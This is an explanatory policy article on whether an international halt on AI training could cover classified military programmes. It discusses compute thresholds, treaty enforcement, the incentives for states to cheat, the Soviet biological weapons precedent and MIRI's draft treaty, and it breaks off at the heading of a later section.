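# International limits on AI development and the problem of classified defence programmes

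## What a halt would prohibit and what classified defence work is

A halt on AI development is a legal ban on training AI systems beyond a stated level, either for a fixed period or until governments agree to lift it. No international halt exists. People who want one mostly argue that AI systems may soon become too capable for anyone to control, and that no company or country will stop while its rivals keep going, so only an agreement among states could stop them all. A common objection is that an agreement might stop publicly known laboratories while armed forces and intelligence services continue in secret, either because the law exempts them or because they break it undetected. De facto development means AI development that continues in this way after international law has halted or limited it.

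In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no major laboratory stopped. In October 2025 the institute published a short statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work) until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public supports it. In September 2026 a little-known Anthropic engineer resigned and urged a pause, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI then asked for a slower pace, according to América TeVé's *Fundadores de empresas de IA y capitalistas de riesgo celebran exhorto*. Some critics saw the executives' manifestos as attempts to attract investors before stock-market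 listings, and President Trump replied that the only safeguard AI needs is a strong and intelligent president. A slower pace is much less than a legal prohibition, and neither the 2023 letter nor the 2025 statement explained how a halt would apply to work inside a defence ministry.

### How developers make a frontier model, and why compute is the usual thing to limit

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. It is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that start out random. Developers split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), have the network predict each next token, measure the error, and shift every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Repeating this over trillions of tokens takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised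 chips wired together to work as one machine. Developers then refine the model on smaller sets of examples and on tasks whose answers they can check.

Training an AI model produces a file of numbers. Anyone who has the file can copy it to another data centre and run the model there without doing any training, which is how a commercial model can end up on a military network.

Developers count the work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. A standard estimate for the main run is

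$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. For each token, the prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out the corrections takes about four more. Meta published the figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a model from July 2024: 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the chip Meta used, performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in a real run. Sixteen thousand of them therefore need about 70 days.

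In principle, a halt could restrict the chips, data or algorithms used to build a model. Data and algorithms are information that people can copy, memorise and publish, and an inspector has no obvious way to count them. Chips are physical objects that very few firms can manufacture, and a large training run needs many of them, along with a great deal of electricity and cooling. Laws can also set numerical thresholds for training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes $10^{25}$ FLOP, California's law on frontier models starts at $10^{26}$, and one draft treaty of 2025 would forbid runs above $10^{24}$.

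Training compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Researchers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same compute, so a fixed ceiling permits better models every year unless someone lowers it. Developers can also get more ability from a model after training by letting it compute for longer on each question.

### What international law can and cannot bind

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, usually by signing and then ratifying. A state that has joined can often leave, though it may have to give notice; the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires three months.

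A treaty restricts companies indirectly, through national laws that each member has to pass and enforce. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, obliges every member to forbid the banned activities to people and companies on its territory, with criminal penalties. A halt would likewise need statutes that forbid companies to train above the ceiling and data-centre operators to host such runs, and an agency with the power to check. Negotiators can therefore write a defence exemption into the treaty, or a parliament can add one to the statute that implements it. Legislators already write such exemptions into ordinary AI law. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, points out that the EU's AI Act excludes technology intended exclusively for military use.

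Declarations are weaker than treaties because the governments that endorse them state an intention but take on no legal duty. The main international talks on military AI, a series of summits called Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM), have produced only declarations. Horowitz and Kahn report in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that about sixty countries endorsed each of the 2023 and 2024 documents, but only thirty-five endorsed the one from the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the third document. The commitments were mild, such as using AI in line with the existing laws of war. According to the Belfer Center paper, there is no global agreement on military uses of AI, only overlapping non-binding frameworks. A halt that covered armed forces would have no existing treaty on military AI to build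 on.

### Three routes to de facto development

Classified programmes are state work whose existence, purpose or results are secret by law. Secrecy is not in itself a breach. If a defence ministry secretly trained a model well above the ceiling two years into a halt, whether the training was legal would depend on which agreements the state had signed.

If the agreement or the national law leaves defence outside its scope, a defence ministry's data centre houses an exempt programme, and the ministry is acting lawfully. If the state joined an agreement that covers defence, the same data centre houses a covert programme, and the state is in breach. A state that never joined has no obligations to the others under the agreement, whether it hides the work or makes it public.

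The history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) includes military exemptions, secret violations and states that refused to join. Its safeguards agreements let a state without nuclear weapons withdraw nuclear material from inspection for certain military uses, such as submarine fuel. Iraq, a member, ran a secret enrichment programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. India and Pakistan never joined and tested weapons openly in 1998.

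People who say that "the military would just carry on" often treat three different cases as one, though they need largely different remedies. If the agreement exempts military work, better drafting can close the exemption. If a member runs a covert programme, catching it takes verification, meaning methods by which one party gains confidence that another is keeping the agreement. If a state is outside the agreement, members can only use persuasion, trade restrictions and threats.

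### What is publicly known of classified AI work

Most of the detailed public evidence comes from the United States. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, sorts its cloud systems by Impact Level. Level 5 is for sensitive but unclassified information, level 6 for classified data, and level 7 for top secret and other highly sensitive material, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026).

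The strongest evidence is a set of documents that The Intercept, a US news outlet, obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. They run to more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, and concern contracts that the department signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) describes deals for prototypes, worth up to $200 million each, that became the basis of the AI tools now on classified networks. The applications ranged from logistics to "warfighting". One of the documents covers OpenAI's classified deployment; in September 2026 The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents for the other three companies. The military also wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", as Biddle reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*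 (2026).

Outsiders depend on what officials and companies choose to tell them about how far such models have spread. In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems, through a partnership with the software company Palantir, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). OpenAI reached its own agreement at the end of that month. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the models run only in the cloud, OpenAI keeps control of the safety software around them, and its security-cleared staff stay involved. The company added that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a separate agreement.

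On 1 May the War Department announced in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that eight companies would deploy their AI on level 6 and level 7 networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. This was partly a statement of intent, since a spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the firms were on contract and others were still settling details. DefenseScoop could not establish which of them already had authorisation. The announcement's figure of 1.3 million users refers to GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, rather than to the classified networks. Fortune (2026) notes that the military versions of ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil handle only unclassified information.

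Even an acknowledged programme is hard to follow from outside, as the removal of Claude showed. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and on 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to drop them. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Under Secretary Emil Michael as saying in September that about 90% of the work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month. In October, people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. An official then said that all use had ended, but only after the BBC asked, according to the BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC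 told*. A spokesperson gave the same assurance in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, but nobody outside the department can readily check it.

Commercial and secret work have become harder to separate in other places too. The NSA runs voluntary tests of AI models under a June 2026 executive order (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By August, the White House was working with AI firms on secret safety measures (Tucker, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, 2026).

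There is less evidence about China. The Belfer Center paper describes a policy of "military-civil fusion", which ties civilian AI companies to the armed forces, and laws that compel companies to cooperate with state security organs on request. It gives one modest example of military use, in which researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. The policy and the laws make it plausible that the Chinese military has access to the country's best models, but they do not establish how it uses them.

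### Using a model and training one

Nearly everything above concerns finished models that companies trained in the open and then installed on closed networks. A halt on training would not restrict that use unless its drafters added a rule about it.

Some classified training seems to be coming. In March 2026 the Pentagon was discussing plans to let companies train military versions of their models on classified data, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised in The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Until then, models in classified settings had answered questions about such data but had not been trained on it. The training would take place in accredited data centres, on a copy of an existing model, after trials with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. By December, according to Help Net Security's *Salesforce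 lets agencies train AI models within their own security boundaries* (2026), Salesforce was advertising a product that it says lets agencies train and adapt specialised models inside air-gapped environments, meaning networks with no outside connection.

A compute ceiling set to catch frontier training would miss both the adaptation of an existing model and its heavy use, because each takes far less compute. Training Llama 3.1 405B further on a billion tokens of intelligence reports would take about one part in 15,600 of the compute of its original training run, since compute grows in proportion to the number of tokens. OpenAI says that NATO, which openly uses its models for cyber defence, has processed up to 300 billion tokens a month (Yeni Şafak, *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*). OpenAI does not publish the size of its models, but a month of use at that rate on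 a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B would take well under 1% of the compute used to train it.

The claim that an armed force is already secretly training its own frontier model is a guess. None of the contracts, announcements or press reports above describes such a project. The Pentagon renamed its chief AI office the "Super Intelligence Office" in November 2026 but said that the office's mission had not changed (Military AI, *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*, 2026). Officials' comments about their own tools suggest that they depend on industry. Michael told Vincent that relying on a single supplier had been a mistake because that supplier might have fallen behind the frontier, which would be an odd worry if the department had a better model of its own. Another official, speaking anonymously, said that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as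 four hours on government systems. However, that official was describing the unclassified platform, whose users would be unlikely to know of a secret training project.

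## The case that a legal halt would leave military programmes running

Some people predict that governments would secretly continue their military AI programmes after a legal halt. Their argument has four premises: advanced AI promises a large military advantage, other states would struggle to detect a breach, no court can force a great power to obey, and each government expects its rivals to cheat. Because the prediction is about how governments would act under a halt, it does not depend on showing that any military has a secret frontier model today.

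### Why governments might cheat

In September 2023 Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, posted *AI pause will likely backfire* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Belrose expected autonomous weapons, being versatile and precise, to be even more powerful than nuclear weapons. On this view, every country would gain by refusing to join a halt, or by joining while "covertly continuing AI research". Nobody yet knows whether AI will be that decisive, and Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, suspect that much of the rhetoric about military AI is not matched by what armed forces actually invest in it. But even a mistaken belief that AI will be decisive could lead a government to cheat.

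Breaches may be hard to see because AI is software. Lamberth and Scharre point out that a "smart" weapon can look the same from outside as a "dumb" one. A state could also load different software as soon as inspectors leave, which is much quicker than building another missile. This argument is strongest for finished weapons, since the chips and power needed to train a frontier model are harder to hide than code.

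The premise about courts is the least controversial. The International Court of Justice can hear a case between states only if they have accepted its jurisdiction, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto any attempt to enforce its rulings. In 1986 the court found that the United States had broken international law by backing rebels in Nicaragua. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, and it then vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply. Other states may do nothing even when they all know about a breach. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) gives the example of the Treaty of Versailles, which limited German armaments after the First World War. The other powers knew that Germany was violating it but lacked the political will to act.

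Each government's choice also depends on what it expects of the others. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two parties does better by breaking a deal whatever the other does, yet both are worse off if both break it than if both keep it. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, used the phrase at the military AI summit in A Coruña in February 2026, saying that governments wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves in comparison with their adversaries (The Straits Times, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*). He was talking about voluntary principles, however, not a halt. He also thought that the speed of Russia and China made work on responsible use more urgent.

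American officials had said similar things about the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter. John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, opposed it because "potential adversaries overseas" would not stop, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO* (2023). Senator Mike Rounds, who led the Senate's AI caucus, feared that a pause would put the United States six months to a year behind. In Fox News' *Elon Musk, tech leaders call for major halt to AI systems*, he objected to any pause unless China was prepared to "show evidence" that it would do the same. Both men were responding to a voluntary pause without a treaty. Rounds was in effect asking for verification, so his objection would be much weaker against a halt that included it.

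Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a US defence think tank, make the much more direct accusation that China favours AI arms control because it "intends to cheat". They argue that American companies would obey a treaty because US courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They add that China is behind in models and chips, so it would benefit from slowing everyone else down. As evidence, they cite China's record on trade agreements, as well as German and Soviet breaches of older arms treaties, but nothing that shows what Chinese officials plan to do under an AI treaty.

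Dodge and Hochberg also call verification against an adversary "almost impossible", since the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign. (They say that Claude wrote most of the section containing this claim.) That is a good reason to doubt that inspectors could police how people use a model, but it matters less for a ban on training, which inspectors could check without knowing the model's purpose. They say that computing capacity is not suited to inspections or ceilings either, yet they propose instead that the United States and its allies deny China advanced chips. That policy depends on tracking the same hardware, and they concede that smugglers and cloud services already get around the present controls.

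Some sceptics of arms control still want international rules. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) describes traditional arms control as ill-suited to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. It proposes new arrangements, including an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian applications.

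### When a secret breach pays

Suppose a state gains $G$ from a breach that nobody detects and loses $L$ if others catch it, and that the chance of being caught is $p$. Compared with keeping the agreement, the breach is worth on average

$$(1-p)G - pL$$

This is above zero, so the breach pays, when

$$p < \frac{G}{G+L}$$

If a state would gain as much from undetected cheating as it would lose from being caught, cheating is worthwhile whenever the chance of detection is below 50%. That threshold rises to 90% if the gain is nine times the loss, and falls to 10% if the loss is nine times the gain. If AI would bring decisive military power, deterrence would therefore require nearly perfect detection or a very large penalty.

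Suspicion of a rival can further raise the detection rate needed for deterrence. If $G$ equals $L$ for a government, a 50% chance of detection is just enough to deter it. But suppose the government thinks there is an even chance that its rival is cheating, and that avoiding being left behind by a cheating rival is worth three times $L$. An undetected breach is then worth $2L$ on average (the mean of $L$ and $3L$), and the required detection rate rises to 67%. Suspicion has this effect only when a government fears falling behind more than it values getting ahead, but officials such as Rounds and Sherman do talk that way.

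The $p$ in the formula has to be the chance of detection *in time*. Once a state has finished training a model, it can copy it to other sites before anybody reacts, so finding or even destroying the data centre afterwards would not undo the breach. If monitors have a 5% chance each month of noticing a secret project, they would catch a six-month project about 26% of the time, a one-year project 46% of the time and a two-year project 71% of the time. If the other states need six months to agree on a response, they have to find the two-year project within its first 18 months, and the chance of that is 60%. Cheating is therefore much riskier when the hidden programme takes longer.

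Detecting a breach also achieves nothing if nobody responds. If monitors have a 90% chance of spotting a breach in time, but there is only a 50% chance that other governments will then act, the chance that the violator faces consequences is only 45%. The Treaty of Versailles is the extreme case, because breaches were almost certain to be detected but drew hardly any response.

### Which developers would be left

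Belrose also argued that a halt would stop only the developers who obey the law, including the companies that publish their results, let outsiders test their models and answer to courts and journalists. Illegal laboratories would continue, perhaps by renting hardware in countries outside the halt, and Belrose expected them to put much less emphasis on safety. The least cautious researchers would take jobs, possibly remote ones, at laboratories in countries that had not paused.

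Belrose was mainly concerned with private laboratories and a halt that only some countries had joined, but the reasoning also applies to covert military programmes. A ministry that is breaking a treaty cannot publish its accidents or invite outside testers without revealing the breach. Exempt programmes pose a milder version of the same problem, since they are legal but still classified. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) lists both possibilities among the ways a pause could go wrong. A national security exemption could push AI work from the civilian sector into the military one, and an international agreement could turn into a prisoner's dilemma in which some parties cheat.

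A halt could reduce the total danger even though, as the selection argument shows, it would make the average developer less careful. Suppose nine open developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and one secret developer has a 5% chance. If the risks are independent, the combined risk is about 13%. A halt that removed the nine open developers and left the secret one unchanged would cut this to 5%. The halt would make things worse only if the secret programme became more than two and a half times as dangerous.

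Under a halt, a secret programme might rush because it feared discovery, or it might end up alone at the frontier with nobody able to counter what it built. Belrose worried mainly that safety research would stall, because researchers need to test their methods on the newest models, which a halt would deny them. A secret programme would then have less published safety research to draw on. But classified users currently depend heavily on commercial companies, so stopping those companies might also slow the secret work.

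### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The strongest precedent for the case against a halt is the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, which expanded enormously at about the time the country joined a treaty banning such weapons.

The Soviet military had worked on biological weapons since 1928. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was ending its offensive programme, and the country destroyed its stockpiles over the next few years. Britain proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons everywhere. Moscow opposed the idea at first but changed its position in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. However, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme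 at the end of 1971, which meant the Soviet leadership had decided to break the ban before its diplomats signed it.

Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, gives much of the credit for that decision to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for genetic engineering, in which Soviet science was far behind the West. He seems to have concluded that the leadership would fund weapons more readily than medicine. He supposedly said that the Central Committee would give no support for ten drugs but everything for one weapon, though Zilinskas warns that the quotation may be apocryphal. The other man, General Yefim Smirnov, ran the existing programme and wanted to save it from colleagues who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision, including the high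 probability that the programme would stay secret.

Belief in American cheating also played a part. Former Soviet weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they had to attend KGB briefings, where they heard that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that their country had to do the same. This was false, but the Americans had helped to spread it. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran a disinformation campaign aimed at Soviet intelligence, and after Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that a covert American programme was continuing. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the campaign ended by the middle of that year. In their 2012 book, Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' review of the book, *The History of the Soviet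 Biological Weapons Program*.

It is unclear how much the disinformation mattered. Leitenberg notes that the Central Committee documents now available, which date from 1986 to 1992, never mention it. Zilinskas thinks the most senior intelligence officers had access to raw reports showing that the Americans had stopped, but may not have passed them on. If he is right, the expectation that a rival would cheat was partly an honest fear among people lower down and partly a convenient argument for officials who wanted the programme anyway.

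The new programme's cover was Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that presented itself as part of the pharmaceutical industry. The programme was classified more highly than the nuclear programme because the work was about to become illegal. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in the programme, while *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants. Some estimates collected by the Federation of American Scientists put the workforce above 40,000. The programme's scientists worked on making plague resistant to antibiotics and found a way to mass-produce the Marburg virus, for which there was no vaccine. At least seven factories were kept ready to produce thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of receiving an order.

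Western intelligence agencies missed most of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the United States suspected otherwise but could not prove it. The episode supports the selection argument, since the authorities protected the secret instead of warning the public. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the programme's main institutes, defected to Britain and revealed an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Zilinskas dates the defection to March, while Leitenberg, his co-author on the 2012 book, dates it to late October.

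Exposure did not end the programme quickly. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close it. Politburo documents show that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme, but he repeatedly denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992 and promised to end it. That year Ken Alibek, another senior figure in Biopreparat, defected to the United States. *Biohazard*, his memoir, describes a twenty-year build-up that began with Moscow's endorsement of the convention. In September 1992 Russia agreed to let the Americans and British into its military biological facilities, but its negotiators dragged out the access talks until they collapsed. The three main military sites have never opened to outsiders, and under Vladimir Putin the government went back to denying that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive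 programme.

Pasechnik defected about seventeen years after the convention was signed, so detection came far too late to prevent anything. The penalty was also small, and Western governments even paid to convert some of the civilian sites to peaceful work. But the Soviet Union gained nothing decisive from this huge violation. Its bombs and spray systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, and in 1990 its stockpiles still consisted of ordinary strains rather than genetically engineered ones. People who expect secret AI work to achieve much more need an argument from the nature of AI, because this precedent does not support that expectation.

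### Replies to the argument

The usual reply to the Soviet example is that the convention had no inspections. Britain's draft had included on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed it when they negotiated the final text. The case is therefore good evidence that a great power will cheat on a treaty it has signed when nobody is checking, but much weaker evidence about a halt with inspectors and monitored data centres. Two other cases, however, are reasons not to rely too heavily on inspections. Iraq hid its enrichment programme while it was under nuclear safeguards, and Russia promised in 1992 to give access to its military laboratories and then withheld it.

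Lamberth and Scharre offer a broader reply, based on more than a century of attempts at arms control. They found that legal status had little effect on whether states showed restraint. States have broken binding treaties and kept to informal arrangements such as the Missile Technology Control Regime, which limits exports of certain missiles. Lamberth and Scharre argue that states comply mostly because of reciprocity, the fear that a rival will respond in kind. They cite political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. If they are right, the lack of a court that can compel a great power is less of a problem than it seems, because successful agreements never depended on courts.

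Whether states want restraint depends on how they weigh a weapon's military value against its horribleness, by which Lamberth and Scharre mean effects that are inhumane, indiscriminate or destabilising. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, but states have outlawed chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones because nuclear weapons are much more useful to them. Arms control therefore succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. A halt would be less likely to succeed if governments came to see advanced AI as Belrose did.

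Their other conditions concern whether restraint is practical:

- *The rule has to be clear.* Before the First World War, states banned poison gas only when projectiles released it, and at Ypres in 1915 Germany opened canisters instead.
- *States have to be able to comply.* Britain and Germany at first avoided bombing each other's cities in the Second World War, until German bombers flew off course in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint was soon gone.
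- *States have to be able to check on each other.* They have done this with inspections in some cases and with their own intelligence services in others.
- *Few parties should be needed.* During the Cold War, an agreement between two superpowers was often enough.

A ban on all military AI would do badly on these tests. Lamberth and Scharre consider it unworkable and compare it to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization". A ceiling on training compute does better because it is a number, which makes it fairly clear, and nobody is likely to carry out a months-long training run on thousands of chips by accident. A few countries also control the most important stages of chipmaking. Lamberth and Scharre argue that restricting large-scale compute could work even if some chips got past the controls, because a violator would still need a great many. They also warn that controlling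 compute becomes much less effective once a model exists, so armed forces could keep exploiting the models they already have.

Other writers question whether governments are in a prisoner's dilemma. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven in Belgium, disputes that racing is always the best strategy, whatever the rival does, and argues that a moratorium serves a state's own interest under certain conditions. It concedes that whether those conditions currently hold is a separate question. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it believes the other will too. It argues that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, racing towards it invites war between great powers, risks losing control of the system and undermines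 liberal democracy at home.

On this view, $G$ in the formula is much smaller than the hawks assume and may be negative, since a secret programme that succeeded could destroy the state that ran it. If $G$ is negative, a government has no reason to cheat even if it is certain that nobody would notice. But this argument will persuade only governments that share the fear of losing control. A defence ministry that trusts its engineers to control the system will still expect a large gain, and it has reason to suspect that its rivals do too.

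## The case that a halt can cover military programmes too

People who want a halt mostly accept that governments would be tempted to cheat, so they try to design agreements that could work between states that distrust each other. The stricter of the two detailed designs, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, would stop AI from advancing, possibly for decades. The other, from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, would have the United States and China slow down together and raise a shared limit over time. Both designs restrict chips regardless of who owns them, so a defence ministry's data centre would face the same limits as a company's.

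### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (November 2025) drafted fifteen treaty articles, with a commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They call their numbers best guesses and admit the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

The United States and China would sit on an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, so each would have a veto. They could admit other members later. Below the council, a Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections and keep the definitions up to date. Its director-general could tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

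Article IV bans any training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP, about one thirty-eighth of the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. For a run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, the developer must hand over its code, data and compute estimate beforehand and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before the run can start. Runs below $10^{22}$ FLOP need no permission. Further training of existing models has a separate ceiling of $10^{23}$ FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed $10^{24}$ FLOP, and a treaty could not recall the many that their developers had released for anyone to download.

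Each member has 120 days to find every chip cluster on its territory with more than 16 H100-equivalents and move it to a site declared to the technical body. Owners keep their chips and can still use them for permitted work, such as running existing models. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and approval. Monitors track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and the council may cap how many the world makes each year.

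The 16-chip limit fits the training thresholds. At the speed assumed earlier for Meta's chips, 40% of $10^{15}$ operations a second, 16 H100s reach the lower threshold in

$$\frac{10^{22}}{16 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 18\ \text{days}$$

The upper threshold is a hundred times higher, so reaching it takes about five years. Scher and colleagues get shorter times, 7.3 days for the lower threshold and two years for the upper, because they assume 50% use and a more compact number format that the chip handles twice as fast. On either estimate, the owner of a small unmonitored cluster could carry out a run large enough to need approval, but would have to keep the chips running for years to reach the banned level.

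A state might try to get around this by scattering its chips. A thousand groups of 16 H100s would contain as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, and together they could pass $10^{24}$ FLOP in under two days. The draft therefore counts chips as one cluster if they share a building, have a fast connection or work on the same job over a network. It also restricts research into training methods that work across scattered sites.

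At declared sites, monitors could use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and readings of power, heat and network traffic. They could also rerun some of the declared work to check that the operator had described it truthfully. A simpler precaution is to connect the chips with slow cables. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so a cluster on a slow network can still run models but is poor at training them. Wherever monitors are not satisfied, the operator has to switch the chips off.

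Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a legal training run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would produce a model that would take about $2.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train today, six times Llama's total. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI and on more efficient AI chips. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, few enough to make such checks conceivable.

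Punishment starts with sanctions and visa bans. If those fail, Article XII allows any member to take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The other members promise not to retaliate. A state can withdraw with 12 months' notice, four times as long as the NPT requires. But during that year it has to destroy its large clusters or hand them over, and it can still be attacked after it leaves.

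### What the draft provides for armed forces

No article exempts military work. Under Article IV, each member agrees not to carry out oversized training runs itself or to permit them in its jurisdiction, and this binds its defence ministry directly. A secret military run above the ceiling would therefore be a covert programme that the government could not defend as exempt. Negotiators could weaken this rule, and Scher and colleagues accept that powerful states will join only on terms that suit their national security.

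Article VII makes one concession to military secrecy by letting the technical body vary its methods according to how likely a site is to do AI work and how sensitive the site is for national security. At the more sensitive sites, inspectors might rely more on automated monitoring and have less physical access. According to the commentary, armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all of their data centres, some of which exceed the 16-chip limit but do nothing related to AI. Monitors would still have to establish that no prohibited training was taking place there. Scher and colleagues worry that other members might find the different treatment unfair.

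A more serious difficulty is that automated monitoring does not yet work well enough. Scher and colleagues say that today's technology probably has security flaws that would let an owner get around it, so they want inspectors on site at first. They cite an estimate of two to five years for building secure monitoring into chips. Until then, if the technical body applied the draft's rules, a military site that kept inspectors out would have to leave its AI chips switched off.

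The rules on training data would also be hard for a defence ministry to accept. For example, the Pentagon planned in March 2026 to train existing commercial models on classified data. Training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B on a billion tokens of intelligence reports takes about $2.4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, which is below the threshold for approval, but a run on just over four billion tokens would cross it. The Pentagon would then have to give international staff supervised access to the classified data, and an on-site Chinese inspector would have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors could not take any data away, but the Pentagon would probably still be worried about giving them access.

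The articles contain no general exception for defensive work either. The technical body may allow larger runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and "other activities deemed safe". A ministry that wanted to train a large model to find and repair software flaws would have to apply under the last category, and either the United States or China could veto the application. Research on specific applications remains legal if it does not advance general abilities. The examples in the text include drug discovery and climate modelling, but no military work.

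Armed forces would, however, keep their existing models and could go on running them on monitored chips, for attack as well as defence, because the draft restricts making new models much more than using old ones. It also largely excludes weapons with small AI systems on board. Leaving these out may be sensible. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, regards some international AI agreements as verifiable, but thinks detailed rules for mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons would face severe political obstacles.

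A government that suspects another of hiding a training run on a military base can ask for a challenge inspection, and if the council approves, the host has to open the site within 24 hours. But approval takes consensus, and the council consists of the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own bases. The host also has a say over who the inspectors are. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sister version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of fifteen that can order an inspection by majority vote. That removes the veto, though a great power that lost the vote could still refuse to let the inspectors in.

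For the two countries most suspected of cheating, the November draft relies mostly on each country's own spies to watch the other, and on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues concede that foreign intelligence services may be unable to see what happens inside a military facility, and they would offer whistleblowers protection and asylum. A whistleblower exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, but only after about seventeen years.

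### Plan A and the shared ceiling

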